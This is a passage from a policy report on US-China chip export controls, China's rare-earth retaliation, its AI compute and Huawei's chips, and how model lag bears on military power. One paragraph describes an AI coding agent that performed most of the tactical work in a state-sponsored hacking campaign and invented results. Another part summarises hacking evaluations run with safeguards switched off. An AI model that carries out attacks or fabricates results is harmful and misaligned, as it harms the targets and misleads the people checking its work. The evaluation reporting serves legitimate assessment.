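The truce did not stop all new restrictions. In June 2026, China imposed export controls on ten American companies in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). One was MP Materials, the main American producer of rare earths. China also restricted 46 companies from its government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*).

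### November 2026

Negotiators agreed in September to extend the truce temporarily, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*. China extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls on 9 November, the day BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later BIS released its rule on remote access to AI chips. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington refrains from new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals. China's foreign ministry said that the rule "runs counter to the consensus" and promised "necessary measures". China had a lot to lose from the rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas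 data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027.

China could also have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban end on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The Straits Times suggests several reasons for this restraint. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a party leadership congress in 2027, and he expected to meet Trump again in December. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing was waiting to see what the United States decided and still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. The rule also still allowed Chinese companies to rent computing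 power inside the United States.

The episode is evidence that China cannot block every new American control. Washington tightened its chip rules during the truce, and China was still shipping minerals two weeks later. But the extension lasts only two months, and officials may not have begun to enforce the new rule seriously by then. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, wants larger and faster shipments before he will consider extending the agreement beyond 10 January.

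### Should security controls be negotiable?

Washington gave up, or at least set aside, the design-software ban and the Affiliates Rule during disputes in which China could seriously damage American manufacturing. Neither measure failed for technical reasons. In exchange, Washington got mostly a return to the mineral supply it had before the disputes.

Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) warned that such bargains create the impression that national security can be traded for commercial gain. It urged Washington to specify which security controls are not negotiable and to reassure allies and companies that it will apply its rules consistently. It did not object to relaxing other controls as part of a trade deal.

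There are good reasons to protect a core of controls in this way. If restricting minerals wins relief from one chip rule, Beijing will be tempted to do the same over the next one. Allies also have less reason to give up sales by matching an American control if Washington may drop it a few months later. A Dutch minister who stopped ASML from servicing machines in China, for example, would look foolish if American companies could resume the same work after a summit.

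Declaring a control non-negotiable does not reduce China's leverage, however, because a president can reverse the declaration as easily as the rule if American car and missile factories are running out of magnets. Congress could make a control more durable by putting it into law, as the defence bill would do with its temporary ban on Blackwell-class chips. The president could not then offer to lift the ban unless the law included a waiver. But he would also have less to offer if China cut off minerals in response, so the shortage might last longer for American manufacturers.

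How much China can demand also depends on what the control restricts. A rule that covers thousands of subsidiaries gives Beijing more reason to retaliate than one that blocks exports of a single kind of machine. This is a reason to keep the list of controls short, even for people who would otherwise want a longer one.

### How quickly can others replace Chinese supply?

China's leverage will weaken if its customers find other suppliers or stop needing the metals. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that customers have more reason to do both each time China restricts exports. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths. The article does not estimate how long the change would take. Carmakers are also a favourable example, because they redesign their products every few years, while an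 arms maker that changes the magnet in a missile has to test the missile again.

Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supplies is slow. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then built up stocks, reduced its use of the metals and financed Lynas, a company that mines them in Australia. More than a decade later it still bought roughly 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

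The United States started later but is spending more. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, Chinese producers can undercut new competitors and drive them out of business. The company planned to start up a much larger magnet factory in 2028. China's export controls on MP Materials suggest that Beijing takes this effort seriously.

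Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable at Chinese prices, but the chemistry is decades old. Copying ASML's best machines is much harder. If Western governments keep paying for new refineries, China's chokepoint will probably weaken before the American and allied one does. For the next few years, though, China's controls can do damage faster, because a shortage of magnets can stop an assembly line within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips holds back AI development gradually.

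A government that expects retaliation could therefore build up stocks before it announces a control. Gallium would be fairly easy to stockpile, since American industry uses only about 20 tonnes a year. Magnets would be harder, because manufacturers order them in particular shapes and grades for each product. A stockpile of refined metal would be of little use without factories to turn it into magnets.

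## Do the controls change China's AI and military strength?

Lost exports and the risk of a magnet shortage are worth accepting only if the controls weaken China's armed forces, which they can do only indirectly. Fewer chips should leave China with less compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Its companies should then build weaker models, which should leave its army and hackers less capable than they would have been. There is good evidence that China is short of compute, mixed evidence that its models are weaker as a result, and very little evidence about its forces.

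### How far behind China is in compute

Epoch AI traced AI chips through customs and production data and found that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That lead of about seven to one leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, compares the compute installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use and puts the lead at about six to one. The Institute for Progress puts it at 16 to one, but counts only the compute used to train models, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report.

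Estimates of China's total compute are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates from colleagues at the newsletter. The first, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, is the sum of shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented chips. The second, 2.8 million, is based on how much compute China's AI companies need for their work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and came out a day after the first. IFP's figure for October 2026 is 4.6 million, and IFP expected 8.8 million in 2027.

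The table breaks down the 2027 forecast. The Straits Times gives the shares for rented and smuggled chips. If all of those chips are American, the last two rows follow from IFP's estimate that 65 percent of the total would be American designs.

| Source of China's compute, end of 2027 | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | Nearly a third | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled | 7% | About 0.6 million |
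| Other American designs, mostly bought lawfully | About 26% | About 2.3 million |
| Chinese designs | About 35% | About 3.1 million |

IFP made this forecast before the November rule on remote access. If the rule ended all renting, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. That is still far more than the 3.6 million it had in October 2026, excluding rented chips, so even a perfectly enforced rule would slow the growth of China's compute but not stop it.

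American controls also account for only part of the gap. Chan, of Brookings, attributes it to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing's own policy also contributes to the gap. The American cap would have let China buy about a million H200s, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. If Beijing had let them all in, China's total of H100-equivalents would have risen by more than a fifth.

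Still, the unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in a year. Chinese companies would not bid up prices like that if money were their main constraint.

### What Huawei can make

Chinese designs could in principle fill the gap, but Huawei's chips provide far less compute than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined compute of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide as much compute as 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, had reached about the same percentage by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips.

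The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 use a slower, more common kind of memory, and the other 510,000 use foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

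The shortage has affected Huawei's designs. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two pieces of processor silicon, each about 665 square millimetres. Many of these pieces reportedly came from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and its two pieces are only about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them because large pieces are more likely to contain a defect, which is costly on SMIC's less mature process. The version of the 950 with ordinary memory also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei is evidently short of both processor silicon and fast memory, which American and allied controls restrict.

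If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its yearly output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory production grows eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most about a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

But China needs far less computing power than Nvidia produces worldwide to train a leading model. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But at the efficiency of a well-run H100 cluster, Huawei's data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule, in about five weeks.

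Huawei has had trouble reaching that efficiency. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Does less compute mean weaker models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, counting from when an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. IFP puts the gap at about six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine.

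Others see almost no gap between American and Chinese AI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford University study which concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". But Stanford's comparison also covers research and citations, in which China is strong. The ability of the best models is a better measure for judging military strength, and most assessments still find that China's best models lag by several months.

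A lag of half a year is surprisingly short for a country with a sixteenth of the training compute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If ability depended on spending alone, a sixteenfold disadvantage would put China two to four years behind. Because a dollar buys more compute each year, the lag would be somewhat shorter than that, but still well over six months.

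A ban on chips sets Chinese models back much less than one would expect from the gap in compute. American compute is split among several competing laboratories, which repeat much of each other's work. Chinese developers have become good at saving compute, and they can read published research. They also learn from American models through distillation, which IFP considers one of the main reasons they keep up.

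The shortage may harm Chinese companies' services more than their models. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and paused new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. DeepSeek and Tencent's chief scientist have named a lack of computing power or chip production as a bottleneck. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei sells substitutes for the restricted American chips. The developers are more believable because admitting a shortage doesn't help them attract customers.

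### The Kimi K3 tests

The best direct comparison of Chinese and American models on a task with military value is a hacking test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute ran it jointly in July 2026, comparing Kimi K3 with American closed models.

The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks. In each one, the model is given a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and has to write an attack that uses it. A model gets partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most dangerous step, running code of its own choice on the target. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

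The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about twenty computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But on average it completed fewer steps than the American models, which points to a real gap. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for noisy behaviour and a deliberate way in, so an attack on a well-run military network would be much harder for all the models.

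These results were soon out of date. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Since Moonshot has published the weights, a military unit could also try to restore the missing knowledge with further training.

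American models improved over the same months, so a higher score for K3.1 doesn't prove that the gap has closed. But according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking shrank in 2026. Progress has been uneven. In late 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, to be only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

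### Which military uses need large clusters?

A lag in models weakens an army only if the army needs the newest ones. The table draws on cases from earlier sections.

| Military work | Hardware it takes | Would a national shortage stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting targets from a drone | One module costing $249 | No |
| Cracking passwords or modelling radar signals | A few servers | No, though it may cause delays |
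| Adapting an open-weight model to military data | Sixteen H200s, in one university's case | No |
| Running a copy of Kimi K3 | At least 20 H200s | Not for one copy, perhaps for thousands |
| Training a leading model | Tens of thousands of chips | Possibly |

Much traditional military computing belongs near the top of the table. The heaviest nuclear weapons modelling on the Stanford list from the 1990s ran at 76,000 MTOPS, or about 0.08 trillion operations per second. One H100 performs more than 30 trillion operations per second at the high precision this work needs. Weapons laboratories now run much larger simulations, but a country with a few hundred data-centre chips can do what the 1990s controls tried to prevent.

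Large clusters matter for general-purpose models that can plan, write software and find flaws in existing software. An army could run thousands of copies of such a model to analyze intercepted messages or attack many networks at once, but it would need many chips as well as a good model. A chip shortage could therefore limit Chinese forces even if their best model were as good as the American ones, unless Beijing took chips from civilian users.

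Having weaker domestic models may do little to limit China's hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. The hackers used an American model over the internet, so chip controls could not stop them. They mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and a model six months behind the best would probably have done this nearly as well. The agent also invented results, so people had to check its work.

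In a test that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in March 2026, a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost only about £65. At that price, an intelligence service can afford to fail many times against weak targets. Chinese models' lag matters more against well-defended targets, where Kimi K3's failure to gain full control on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks would be a serious limitation.

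Speed of adoption may matter as much as model quality. Suppose Chinese companies match a new American model after six and a half months, and the Chinese army takes another six months to start using it. If American forces take 18 months to adopt the original, the Chinese army will have the capability five and a half months earlier. The short deadlines in Chinese military contracts suggest that the army is in a hurry, although many of those projects may have failed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and widespread use of AI than about having the best model.

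Nobody has measured how much the controls have weakened the Chinese armed forces. Small orders for Nvidia chips show that some units want American hardware, but the orders don't show how much worse those units fight without it.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

A control that weakens China now could strengthen it later by pushing it to build its own chip industry. Liu and Lee argue that the controls often have this effect.

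Huawei's sales figures support advocates of continued chip sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, and attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official sales after Washington restricted the H20. More customers should also improve Huawei's software, as those advocates have warned.

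But China had wanted its own chips for years. In 2014 it set up a state investment fund for the industry with about 139 billion yuan, and a second round raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of making 70 percent of the country's core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. In February 2022, eight months before the first American chip rule, Beijing also launched a national plan for data centres in its western provinces (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*), though this is weaker evidence because data centres can run on foreign chips.

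American pressure also began before 2022, so these dates are not conclusive. The United States cut off ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, and the second round of the fund came after both. The third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, but China has spent more on it since they started. We can't tell from the totals how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

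The answer also depends on the control. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, whereas restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make. In 2026 the limit on production matters more, because Huawei has enough orders but too little memory. For this reason, IFP argues that selling China more American chips would do little to slow Huawei. It adds that Beijing will reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 has since supported this prediction.

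The table gives the American lead in compute under two Rhodium scenarios. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies. In the other, Washington strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing the H200.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
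| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls make it grow quickly, the American lead in 2030 is five to one under either policy, and Washington will have given up the sales for only a few years of extra lead. Epoch's estimates suggest that slow growth is more likely, because money and customers can't quickly replace the missing machines and memory. That favours strict controls until about 2030. This reasoning is less informative about the following decade, when a Chinese toolmaking industry built up under the embargo might start supplying those machines.

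### What a delay is worth

The CoCom embargo probably delayed Soviet electronics by a few years at most, and the current controls may be delaying China's best models by some months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how AI develops.

Rhodium says the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Laboratories already use AI for some of this work. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect that models will soon be able to do all of it without people. They expect progress to then speed up so much that whoever gets there first may gain a decisive lead. On that view, a six-month lead could matter more than a lead of several years did in the Cold War. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise treats advanced AI, rather than the chip industry, as the real stake.

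Some supporters of delaying China's AI progress also cite safety. If self-improving systems are dangerous, the United States may want to slow its own development to make them safe, but it can take that time only if China is not about to overtake it. A larger lead would give it more time for testing.

Jensen Huang and others expect AI self-improvement to be another step in the normal course of AI development. If they are right, China will reach each level of ability a few months after the United States, and neither military will gain a lasting advantage from being first. Delaying China would then bring mainly small, temporary benefits, which would have to outweigh lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

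A lag has at least one benefit even if progress is gradual. When a closed American model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can let trusted organisations use it to repair their systems before a comparable model is available to everyone. A six-month lag gives them six months to make those repairs. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the best models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so part of that time may be wasted.

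Both camps have commercial interests in their forecasts, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Nobody can yet test which view is right. Rhodium judges that full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be getting closer, and that Washington will most likely waver between the two policies. Wavering would hedge between the two views, but it would have serious drawbacks. China would keep investing in its own chips because it could not rely on American ones, and repeated exceptions would let it buy or rent much of the compute the controls were meant to deny it.
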